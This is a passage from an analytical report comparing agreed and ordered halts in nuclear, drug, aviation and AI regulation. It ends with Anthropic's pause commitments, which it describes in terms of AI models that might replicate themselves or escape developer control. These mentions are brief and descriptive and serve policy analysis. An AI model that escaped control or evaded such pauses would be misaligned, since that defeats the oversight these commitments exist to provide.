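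Wu's defense applies more easily to AI development than to reactors, drug factories or airliners, which belong to mature industries. But Wu was mainly comparing threats with industry-wide rules. A halt usually concerns a particular hazard, which can be poorly understood even in a mature industry. When the NRC wrote to Edison in March 2012, nobody had fully explained why San Onofre's tubes were wearing out.

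Noah's objection is strongest when an agency demands something it could not lawfully impose. It has much less force against the San Onofre letter, because the NRC could have ordered the same halt. Philips's agreement to pay the government part of its revenue is more doubtful, because it went beyond the text of the statute.

### Is consent under threat voluntary?

Critics can argue that a company that agrees to stop because it expects an order isn't acting voluntarily, just as someone who chooses to hand money to an armed robber isn't making a voluntary gift. The company would rather keep operating, and it signs only because the regulator can make refusal worse.

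The usual reply is that the regulator, unlike a robber, is threatening a lawful act. If the NRC has good grounds to order a halt, the company has no right to keep operating without facing an order. A $30 million agreed halt is then an offer, because it leaves the company better off than the $80 million ordered halt in the example.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because a threat to do something lawful can still be wrong. A blackmailer may be free to reveal a true and embarrassing secret, but not to demand money for keeping quiet. A regulator's demand must therefore also serve the purpose for which the regulator has the power it threatens to use. Asking a company to keep a damaged reactor shut meets this test. Delaying an unrelated approval to punish a company for arguing would not, and threatening to seize a drug to get advance review of its advertising is doubtful at best.

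A company's consent can be valid without showing what it would have done if left alone. Edison's agreement made it fair to hold the company to its promise, but it is weak evidence that Edison would have waited for approval if no regulator could have required it. Cases in which companies stopped without expecting an order are better evidence of what companies will do when *p* is zero.

### Evidence on responsive regulation

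Nielsen and Parker (2009) pointed out in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers have rarely tested Ayres and Braithwaite's theory as a whole. One difficulty is that people read the theory in different ways. Nielsen and Parker distinguished a "tit for tat" version, in which the regulator matches its response to the company's conduct, from a "restorative justice" version, which relies more on dialogue and repairing harm. A company that obeyed after a penalty but resented the regulator more would look like a success under the first version and a failure under the second.

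*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009) studied inspectors through observation, interviews and a survey. It examined three assumptions of responsive regulation: that it is possible to identify the right enforcement style, that inspectors can apply it, and that they can control its harmful side effects.

*Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a summary of the evidence, reports that without guidance or training, inspectors who use tit-for-tat methods may show favoritism or apply the law unevenly. Uneven enforcement also weakens the threat of an order, because a company that has seen others refuse without consequence may expect to do the same.

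None of this work directly measures how much the threat of an order influences a company's decision to stop. A better test would compare how companies respond to similar requests before and after a regulator gains the power to give orders. The FDA's newer authority to order recalls of controlled substances allows one such comparison, and the bill to extend that authority to all drugs would allow a much larger one.

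## How common, how fast and how well kept agreed halts are

Supporters of agreed halts can claim that most halts are agreed, that companies stop sooner by agreement than under orders, and that they then keep to the agreement. Regulators publish figures relevant to all three claims, but most of these figures count documents, many of which did not lead to a halt.

### Counting letters, orders and decrees

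The NRC issued roughly 195 confirmatory action letters between January 2000 and April 2011, or about 17 a year. That is an upper limit on the number of halts agreed this way, because a letter can record any promise about safety. The NRC Office of the Inspector General cites letters about inattentive security guards, unexpectedly high radiation doses at a research reactor and the performance of a drum for transporting waste. Some recipients may have stopped work, but the auditors did not count how many.

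The NRC may also have started using the letters less. In *Status of Recommendations*, a follow-up to the audit, Dingbaum (2013) reported that the agency had issued only one letter between December 20, 2012, and a review of its letters the following summer. At the earlier rate it would have issued about nine, but about half a year is too short to establish a trend.

The NRC's annual enforcement figures omit confirmatory action letters because the agency does not class them as escalated enforcement. Five of its 73 escalated actions in 2024 were orders. Three were the confirmatory orders already mentioned, one imposed a fine, and one banned someone from licensed work. Most of the orders were therefore agreed, but they were not necessarily halts. The NRC describes two of the confirmatory orders in detail, and both record corrective measures. One involved Curium, which handles medical isotopes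 and had contaminated its site by releasing a shipping cask with a highly radioactive component inside. The other involved Mistras Group, which was alleged to have falsified calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants.

The figures for 2025 are similar. Morgan Lewis reports 71 escalated actions, of which 56 were notices of violation without a fine, 12 were notices with a fine and three were other actions. The NRC issued at least one confirmatory order that year, to the Quad Cities nuclear plant after an incident involving a mispositioned valve, and that order also recorded corrective actions. These figures suggest that the NRC rarely orders a plant to stop, but they don't measure how often plants stop without an order.

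The FDA figures are better evidence of agreement, because an injunction usually stops something. Of the 93 cases Weinman and colleagues counted, 86 had ended in a permanent injunction and five were still in court. One was dismissed on terms that still required the defendant to give up profits, and the parties dropped the other after the firm's president died and its facility was sold.

The other 86 include both consent decrees and injunctions that judges imposed on unwilling firms, so the share of firms that agreed can't be calculated from them. The large majority were probably consent decrees. Weinman and colleagues cite an FDA attorney who said in 1980 that every injunction case during his time at the agency had ended in a consent decree.

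But few of these cases involved anything like a large drug factory. More than half concerned food or dietary supplements. Only nine were against makers of human drugs or devices over manufacturing quality, and the government had brought just three of those since 2016. A drug company that finds a fault on a production line can stop the line on its own, and a count of court cases will miss that halt.

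### Long reactor shutdowns

*Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006) has the closest thing to a count of actual halts. It lists every outage of a year or more at an American power reactor over four decades. Lochbaum found 51 outages at 41 of the 130 reactors ever licensed, lasting nearly 135 years in total. Four followed serious damage such as a fire or a partial meltdown, and 11 were for replacing or repairing a major component. Lochbaum calls the other 36 safety restoration outages, in which the owner had to fix dozens or hundreds of problems that had built up over time.

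Lochbaum classified the outages by cause and did not record who decided on each one. However, his case histories and NRC documents show how eight of the 36 safety outages began:

- The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, voluntarily shut both reactors at its Sequoyah plant in August 1985, after a company it had hired to check its equipment reported very poor results.
- American Electric Power shut both reactors at its D.C. Cook plant in Michigan in September 1997, after an NRC inspection led plant staff to declare the emergency cooling systems inoperable.
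- Davis-Besse in Ohio (2002) and San Onofre's oldest reactor, Unit 1 (1982), were already down for refueling when their owners discovered or disclosed the problems that kept them shut.
- The NRC ordered the halt at Peach Bottom's two reactors in 1987, but one of them was already down for refueling.

An order therefore stopped only one of the eight reactors while it was running. These cases are well documented and may not be typical, but Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found a similar pattern in 1987. It examined five plants with long records of safety violations and found that the NRC had not closed any of them. In all but one case, either an accident left the plant unable to run or the utility shut it down when the problems became severe.

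This is good evidence that nuclear operators usually stop before anyone orders them to, but weaker evidence that the system works. If a regulator hardly ever orders a halt, nearly all halts will be agreed or voluntary, even if many plants that should stop keep running. The GAO also found that the NRC's commissioners could not agree on what kind or severity of safety problem would justify closing a plant.

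A count of halts leaves out plants like Dresden in Illinois, whose two reactors spent seven and a half years on the NRC's watch list, longer than any others except those at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Every other reactor that spent at least three years on the list had an outage of a year or more, but neither Dresden reactor did. Lochbaum could not find out why the NRC had treated them differently.

### Why aviation fits less well

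The FAA issues airworthiness directives much more freely than the NRC issues orders. It uses them for ordinary faults as well as emergencies, and most require an inspection or repair without grounding aircraft. As the MD-11 case showed, a directive doesn't imply that an airline has refused to cooperate.

The four groundings described earlier can count for or against the claim that most halts are agreed, depending on how one classifies them. Each began with at least one airline voluntarily grounding its aircraft, but that stage lasted a few days at most. If they are classified by what kept the aircraft grounded for most of the time, all four were ordered halts.

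The claim that operators usually stop before anyone orders them to is fairly well supported for reactors but only partly true of airlines, several of which kept flying until the FAA acted. No count in any of the three industries supports the stronger claim that most halts rest on an agreement between an operator and its regulator. Many of the halts that supporters of that claim would want to include, such as those at Sequoyah and UPS, began voluntarily, without an agreement.

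### How quickly operators stop

The table separates the time an operator takes to stop from the time a regulator takes to put the halt in writing.

| Case | From danger signal to stop | From stop to letter, decree or order |
|---|---|---|
| San Onofre Unit 3, 2012 | Same day | Letter after eight weeks |
| D.C. Cook, 1997 | Shut after staff declared emergency cooling inoperable | Letter after ten days |
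| Peach Bottom Unit 3, 1987 | Order one week after the NRC's tip, with 36 hours to comply | Order came first |
| MD-11 at UPS and FedEx, 2025 | Three days | Directive about a day later |
| 737-9 at Alaska Airlines, 2024 | Same night | Order within a day |
| 787 at Japanese airlines, 2013 | Nine days after the first fire, hours after the second incident | Japanese order soon afterwards |
| 737 MAX at Southwest and American, 2019 | Three days | Order came first |
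| Philips sleep therapy machines, 2021 | New American sales stopped in the year of the recall | Decree almost three years after the recall |
| Med-Pharmex sterile drugs, 2020 | Unclear | Decree after about sixteen months |
| Totally Cool ice cream, 2024 | FDA suspended registration after inspections | Suspension came first; decree about nine months later |

Operators stopped fastest after a sudden, visible failure, such as a leak or a missing door panel, and did so without needing to negotiate. At San Onofre, the NRC signed its letter the day after it telephoned Edison, but the reactors had already been off for weeks. The letter therefore shows how fast the two sides could agree on terms for restarting, but is little evidence of how fast an agreement can stop a running reactor.

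The table also gives little evidence that agreements are generally faster than orders. The FAA issued its orders within a day or so of the first groundings, and the NRC took a week to issue its Peach Bottom order, including the time spent investigating the tip. Agreement is clearly faster only if the regulator would otherwise have to go to court, as the FDA usually does. Even then, the time from lawsuit to decree can hide a much longer delay. A judge signed the Downing Labs decree four days after the government sued, but FDA inspectors had first listed problems at the plant 33 months earlier.

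Binding agreements tend to be slow. The NRC often negotiates confirmatory orders in mediation, and it issued the Quad Cities order four weeks after the mediation ended. The Mistras order took about nine weeks and the Curium order about fourteen. None of these cases was an emergency, and the NRC could have issued an immediate order if needed. But a regulator that wants both a company's consent and a binding promise can expect to wait longer than it would for a letter or an immediate order.

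All these intervals depend on the starting point chosen. The table measures most of them from an event that everybody noticed, but many dangers build up gradually. After the two reactors at Salem, in New Jersey, shut in 1995, the NRC kept them closed until it was satisfied that the owner had corrected 43 technical problems. According to Lochbaum, the GAO later found that the agency had known about 38 of them before the shutdown, and had known about two of those for nearly seven years.

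At Davis-Besse, which came closer to disaster, workers found on March 5, 2002, that leaking boric acid had eaten away a pineapple-sized area of the reactor vessel's head. The refueling outage had begun on February 16, according to the NRC, so the reactor had already been off for 17 days before anyone knew there was a reason to stop it. In cases like these, most of the delay comes before anyone decides that a halt is necessary, and neither a letter nor an order can shorten that part.

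### The 2012 audit of the NRC's letters

In 2011, the inspector general's auditors found that no NRC office had an adequate list of the letters it had issued to record companies' promises, and some offices were not tracking their letters at all. The agency's manual required each office to keep such a list, with the recipient, the reason, and the date by which the company had finished or would finish the work. Staff explained that they issued too few letters to need a system, or that they relied on another office to keep track. Yet the NRC should be the easiest place to check whether companies keep their promises, because it writes them down and follows them up.

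The auditors found more letters than the offices had reported. One office had missed several of its own because staff filed them under inconsistent descriptions, such as "letter" or "inspection report." Some letters shared the same number. Several letters to reactor operators lacked the required agreement of the head of the reactor office, and several about security lacked that of the security office. The letters closing a case were also hard to find. The auditors concluded that the NRC could not promptly determine whether a company had met all of its commitments.

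The NRC's Office of Enforcement had already found some of the same faults when it audited the letters in 2004. It lacked the authority to make other offices change, and by the time of the later audit it had forgotten about the 2004 one.

The audit covered the NRC's administration and does not show that companies broke their promises. But without a list of its open letters, the agency could not say what proportion of companies complied, so the lack of reported breaches from those years is very weak evidence that there were none.

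The NRC accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations. By August 2013 it had satisfied three of them, which called for a central office to oversee the letters, a single tracking system and regular audits. The first new audit covered one letter, the only one issued since the agency updated its audit procedure. The Office of Enforcement scheduled the next audit for about a year later and planned one roughly every two years after that.

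The remaining recommendation, to make the NRC's guidance documents consistent, took much longer. The agency preferred to collect minor changes to its Enforcement Policy and submit them to the commissioners together. Holahan (2015), head of the Office of Enforcement, reported in *Status of Recommendations* that the commissioners were still considering the change. Six months later, more than four years after the audit, Dingbaum (2016), also in *Status of Recommendations*, was still waiting for it. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation.

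Broken promises should now be easier to trace. Under the inspection procedure in force since April 2026, the NRC tells its inspectors to check whether a company has kept the promises it made in a letter, and to inspect the equipment physically where appropriate. If the company has not kept them, the inspectors must promptly tell the Office of Enforcement.

### Promises broken, kept and waived

CampCo, which distributes watches containing tritium, had accepted a confirmatory order after an earlier enforcement case. In February 2021 the NRC proposed fining it $75,000 for nine violations, including failing to comply with that order. CampCo disputed the fine, and the NRC imposed it in June. The case shows that a company may break even a legally binding promise, but because the promise was binding, the NRC could punish the breach directly.

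A halt can also fail because the regulator gives way, as in Lochbaum's account of San Onofre's Unit 1. Edison shut the reactor for refueling in February 1982. Two months later it told the NRC that some vital equipment would not survive an earthquake of the size specified in then-current rules, and volunteered to upgrade that equipment. In August the NRC made the promise binding by ordering Edison to meet those rules before restarting.

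In 1984 California's utilities commission ruled that Edison could no longer include the reactor in the assets used to set customers' rates unless it was running again by the end of the year. Edison lobbied the NRC, which let the reactor restart in November even though the company had not met the terms of the order. The NRC's general counsel had suggested that the legal reasoning would probably not survive an appeal. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, calls the decision deplorable. Even on a more charitable view, the NRC did not hold Edison to an order that had begun as a voluntary promise once the company faced a financial deadline.

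At Sequoyah, the Tennessee Valley Authority wanted to fix only the type of equipment problem that had led it to shut the reactors. The regulator, the NRC, insisted that it also deal with the wider management failures behind problems at its other plants. The utility declined to hire another independent company to check its work, so the NRC sent its own inspectors, who found more than sixty problems in a single system. The reactors stayed shut until 1988. The utility had been responsible enough to shut them without being told to, but it would probably have restarted them too early if the decision had been its own.

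Some confirmatory action letters seem to have worked as intended. At D.C. Cook, the company promised to correct nine technical issues. The NRC (2000) recorded its review of the work nearly three years later, in June 2000, before Unit 2 restarted. Some halts were much shorter. The NRC wrote to Georgia Power about its Vogtle plant on March 23, 1990, and Ebneter (1990), the agency's regional administrator, cleared the plant to return to power on April 12. He noted that four other commitments in the letter still applied. Those were probably harder to enforce, because the company no longer needed the NRC's permission to restart.

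### The FDA's rarely used powers

Weinman and colleagues knew of fewer than ten publicized cases in two decades in which the FDA had used a consent decree to order a shutdown, recall or other corrective action. They found that the government brought 10 to 15 injunction cases a year from 2013 to 2019. If it obtained at least ten decrees a year throughout the two decades, fewer than one in twenty led to a publicized order.

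One explanation is that a firm has a strong reason to follow the rules when it has just spent months closed and knows that the FDA can close it again without asking a judge. Independent auditors also visit regularly, so the firm can correct small problems before they become serious.

The less encouraging explanation is that firms break their decrees and the FDA overlooks the violations. The agency may not want to cause a drug shortage or put a firm out of business, and it may prefer to settle things with a phone call. The number is also lower because some firms never reopened, so the FDA had nothing to shut down. And the count covers only publicized cases.

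The auditors' reports could help decide between these explanations. If they describe few violations at reopened firms, the threat is probably working, but if they describe many serious ones that the FDA did not act on, the agency is not using its power. Without that evidence, the low number fits either explanation about equally well.

### Which companies get letters

Regulators choose which companies to make agreements with, and the NRC is supposed to choose those it already trusts, so even a complete record of kept promises would not show how well agreed halts would work for all companies.

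Suppose a regulator oversees 100 companies. Eighty are reliable and keep 95 percent of their promises, while the other 20 keep only half. If the regulator writes letters only to the reliable companies, it will find that companies keep 95 percent of the promises they make in letters. If it then starts writing to all 100, the rate will fall to 86 percent, a drop it could not have predicted from its earlier records.

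At the FDA, selection works the other way. Firms under consent decrees have often ignored repeated warnings, so they are probably less reliable than the average firm. If they broke their promises more often than recipients of NRC letters, that would not prove that decrees work less well than letters, because the same firms might have behaved even worse under a letter.

The NRC can also misjudge whom to trust. In March 2001 its inspectors praised Davis-Besse's program for finding and fixing problems, less than a year before workers discovered the corroded vessel head. The agency also doesn't always treat similar conduct the same way. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists contrasts the order that closed Peach Bottom in 1987 with the NRC's much milder response when people there were again caught sleeping on the job in 2007, and says it could find no apparent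 reason for the difference.

Such inconsistency is unfair to the companies, but it would help in measuring how well agreed halts work. If the NRC has sometimes sent letters where it would normally have issued orders, the results would show how less trusted companies behave when they are bound only by a promise.

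## AI systems halted by agreement with regulators

In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta and X (formerly Twitter) to stop using Europeans' social media posts to train AI models. Meta agreed, but X refused and stopped only after the DPC took it to court. The regulator, the law and the activity were nearly the same in both cases, so comparing the two gives some idea of how a cooperative and an uncooperative company behave.

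Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in applying the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to them. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC describes its everyday supervision of AI as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. Companies discuss a product with the agency before launch, and the agency raises any concerns. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

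### Meta's pause

In March 2024, Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The DPC found several problems with the plan and raised them with Meta, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The plan was due to take effect on June 26, according to Silicon Republic.

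Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on June 6 to the data protection authorities of Ireland, Austria, France, Italy and several other countries. Meta met Ireland's Data Protection Commission on June 13 and announced the next day that it would pause.

As at San Onofre, the parties described the halt differently. The DPC welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause its plans". Heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* quotes Meta as saying it was "disappointed by the request" from the DPC. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), and Meta agreed to both requests.

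Meta's pause is the closest AI equivalent to a confirmatory action letter, but much less of it is in writing. The Data Protection Commission's public statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), is three sentences long. It lists no commitments or conditions for ending the pause, and it doesn't say that Meta had to warn the agency before starting. Readers could learn from it only that Meta had paused and that talks would continue.

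Meta had not yet started the training, so it lost time but no work in progress. It also postponed the launch of its AI products in Europe without setting a new date, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). It could still train its models on other data.

That September, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, how the GDPR applies to training AI models. The board issued its opinion in December. Meta began training on the European posts in late May 2025, almost a year after it agreed to wait.

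### X's undertaking to the High Court

X had already been using European users' public posts since May 7, 2024, to train Grok, the family of AI models made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could object from the beginning, but X added a dedicated opt-out only in mid-July, and because of a technical mistake, some users did not get it immediately. According to the DPC, X refused both to stop using the posts and to delay the next version of Grok.

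In early August the Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC had never used this power before, according to its statement *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

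X opposed the application, called the proposed orders "draconian" and asked for more time to reply. The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* reports that the judge, Leonie Reynolds, would not adjourn the case without an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. X promised to stop at 10:30 the next morning. It had resisted the DPC's requests, but without an undertaking it would have had to fight the urgent application before it was ready.

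X made the promise permanent on September 4. It undertook to delete the data and not to process it, and its lawyer said the company had already deleted the data, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). The DPC agreed to end the case without a court order, and X continued to deny that it had broken the law.

X's undertaking is the closest AI equivalent to an FDA consent decree, and breaching either is contempt of court. But a decree like the one against Downing Labs has detailed, public terms. When Lomas asked the DPC whether X's assurance was legally binding, a spokesman replied that X had given the undertaking in the High Court, and he declined to provide more detail (Lomas, 2024, *X agrees to pause use of EU users' data for AI training*).

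X also gave up much less than the DPC had sought. The agency had asked for orders that could have stopped X from using its users' personal data to develop or train any AI system. The DPC described the undertaking as covering only posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1. X's lawyer told the court that the company had used less than 0.001 percent of European users' public posts for training. If that figure was right, the halt was a very small burden on X. Grok remained available in Europe, and the reported terms did not require X to delete or retrain any model already trained on the posts.

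X's promise in August was a halt, since the court was due to return to the matter in September. The permanent version was a ban on using one set of data, and it had no condition under which X could resume.

The settlement also left open whether X had acted lawfully. Noyb filed complaints in nine EU countries and accused the Data Protection Commission (DPC) of being unwilling to enforce the GDPR fully, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The DPC could re-examine X's conduct because deleting the data did not undo the earlier training.

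### More promises to the Irish regulator

The DPC has since obtained similar promises without going to court. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relies on reporting by POLITICO. X had refused such a request in 2024, before the DPC first used section 134. The earlier lawsuit may have made the DPC's requests more persuasive, or the Grok Bot data may have mattered less to X.

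A broader set of promises followed on December 4. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read, probably without the knowledge of the people who had sent them. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the companies have given "clear commitments" that this will not happen. The agency considers such training unlawful and says it will take further action where necessary, and in this respect the arrangement is like a confirmatory action letter. But the DPC did not name the companies, so their users cannot check whether they keep these commitments.

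Talks with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) do not always lead to a pause. LinkedIn told the agency in March 2025 that it planned to start training on European members' data that November. The DPC's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes a review during those eight months in which the agency identified risks and made recommendations. A company that gives that much notice can change its plans before training starts instead of halting it later.

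A formal inquiry does not in itself stop an AI system. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened one into sexualized images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. The commission will decide whether X complied with the GDPR, and that may take far longer than a request to stop.

### Cruise and Waymo

The two best-known halts of driverless cars began with government orders. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set length, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise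 LLC Suspension* (2023).

According to Motor Authority, the DMV had two main reasons. It considered the cars unsafe for public use, and it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED adds that Cruise did not disclose full details of the collision. As at Peach Bottom, the regulator did not trust the company, so it had little reason to accept a promise from it.

Two days after the California DMV suspended its permits, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. Its other cities were Phoenix, Austin and Houston (Hughes 2023, *Cruise Suspends Self-Driving Taxis Across US*). The DMV had no authority there, so this part of the halt was voluntary. Cruise kept operating cars with a human monitor behind the wheel, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Pauses Autonomous Vehicle Operations Nationwide After CA DMV Revokes Permits*.

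The DMV had told Cruise what it must do to regain its California permits. Outside California, Cruise set its own terms, saying it would examine its "processes, systems, and tools" and rebuild public trust. Its driverless taxi service never reopened, because General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. The halt had left resumption open but became permanent, as did the halts of Cantrell and UPS's MD-11s.

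Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went through a narrower version of the same sequence three years later. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three of them had entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and the DMV called the incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of another Waymo car trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

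The order became public six days later. By then Waymo had voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while it evaluated the cars' performance. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo offered freeway rides in five areas. The order covered two of them, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) has the details right, but its headline wrongly implies that the California DMV can halt rides in other states.

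Waymo continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company also said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists aboard. The DMV's restriction has no end date and will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV had already restricted Waymo once, after similar incidents on May 18, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars then drove into construction zones again.

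That history shows a problem with release conditions. A regulator can fairly easily check that a company has changed its software, but it is much harder to know whether the change will work on roads where the cars have not yet driven. Edison had the same difficulty with the tubes at San Onofre. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo can decide for itself when the evidence is good enough.

### ChatGPT in Italy

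Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 shows that a regulator can give an order first and negotiate afterwards. On March 30, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Its concerns included the legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it running elsewhere.

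The two sides then discussed what OpenAI would have to do to restore the service. In April the Garante published a list of measures, most due by the end of the month. For example, OpenAI had to explain more clearly how it used people's data and give them a way to object to the use of that data for training. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, four weeks after blocking it. The Garante continued to investigate, and Lomas notes that in January 2024 it notified OpenAI of several suspected breaches of the GDPR.

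OpenAI did not agree to its halt, but it had some say over how the halt would end. It resumed much sooner under the order than Meta did under its agreement. One likely reason is that OpenAI was losing the use of a working product every day and had a written list of what to fix, whereas Meta had postponed something it had not started and was waiting partly for regulators to agree on the law. The two cases suggest that a clear release condition may affect the length of a halt more than the company's consent does, though two cases can't show that orders generally end sooner than agreements.

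### What the regulators already held

The table separates the California orders from the wider pauses that followed them, because different people could end each one.

| Halt | Who decided to stop | What bound the company | Who could lift the halt | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Meta, at regulators' request | No published commitment; the DPC could go to court | Meta, after talks with the DPC | Users, by complaining to a data protection authority |
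| X, 2024 | X, when the judge required a promise | Undertaking to the High Court | The court, until the promise became permanent | Users, in the same way |
| Training on data from AI agents, 2026 | X and unnamed companies, after talks with the DPC | Their promises, with further action possible | Not stated | Users, though most of the companies are unnamed |
| Cruise and Waymo in California | The DMV | Their permits | The DMV | Cruise had five days to appeal |
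| Cruise and Waymo elsewhere | The companies | Nothing beyond their word | The companies | No formal route |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The Garante | A binding order | The Garante | OpenAI, by appealing to a court |

Strictly speaking, only the halts by Meta and X and the promises about AI agents were agreed with a regulator. In each case, the DPC could already enforce the GDPR and ask a court for an urgent order. The DMV controlled the permits that Cruise and Waymo needed in California, and the Garante could issue a binding order itself. None of these agencies needed a new AI law to act.

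The DPC had the same powers over Meta and X in 2024, so the bargaining model would predict their different responses only if the companies differed in some other way. Meta had less to lose by waiting because it had not yet begun. It may also have valued good relations with the DPC more. X agreed only when it faced a real and immediate prospect of an order.

The pauses outside California are the best evidence here that an AI company will stop without an order. Both companies gave up business outside the DMV's authority. But each had just received an order in California over the same technology, and a fault in how a car handles a construction zone or an injured pedestrian would probably affect its cars in other states too. A crash in Phoenix the following week would have been very hard to defend. Alaska Airlines and UPS were in a similar position when they grounded their aircraft after accidents.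 No company in these cases halted an AI product before a regulator had intervened.

European privacy law also gives outsiders more of a role than the NRC's letters do. Noyb complained before Meta paused, so it could press for the halt itself, whereas Friends of the Earth contested only a restart. A complaint gives people outside the talks a formal way to put their case to a regulator, though it does not guarantee a hearing before a judge.

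All these halts concerned the use of personal data or the deployment of a product. None stopped the training of a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) over concerns about what the model might be able to do. X could keep training Grok on other data, Meta could keep developing its language models outside Europe, and Waymo could keep improving its software while its cars stayed off the freeways. A developer that halted frontier training would give up progress on its main product while competitors continued. The regulators in these cases were also using powers designed to protect privacy and road users.

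## AI developers' promises to pause

None of those halts dealt with the danger that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The main promises to halt over such dangers have been *pause commitments*, which developers write and publish themselves.

A promise to pause "if the model becomes dangerous" omits important details: what event triggers the pause, what activities stop, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, what condition must be met to resume, and who may change the promise. At San Onofre, the NRC judged whether Edison had met the condition for restarting, and Edison could not change the terms on its own. An AI developer usually keeps all these decisions for itself.

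### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

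The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before deploying it, Anthropic had to have experts test it and find that they could not get catastrophically dangerous help from it.

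The trigger was a set of tests that Anthropic would run every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. For example, if a dangerous ability would emerge at 600 units, the tests should give warning at 100. If Anthropic tested at 99 units and found nothing, its next test would come by 396, still below 600.

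If tests raised an alarm before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it would have to wait until the safeguards were in place. Existing customers would keep their current models, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. The policy also allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

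### Changes in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reported that it had failed to follow the policy in several small ways: it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and not designed the tests in one area to show the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin, which Anthropic said nobody could yet estimate reliably.

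Anthropic made two further changes shortly before the level 3 rules first applied. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. On May 14 it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal one and that the main dangers at that level did not depend on insider theft. It activated its level 3 safeguards later that month.

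The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rules to avoid a delay, and each change may have been sensible. But a developer learns how burdensome a promise is as the time to keep it approaches, when it also has the most reason to amend it. The changes left the central promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

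### Version 3.0 and the conditions about competitors

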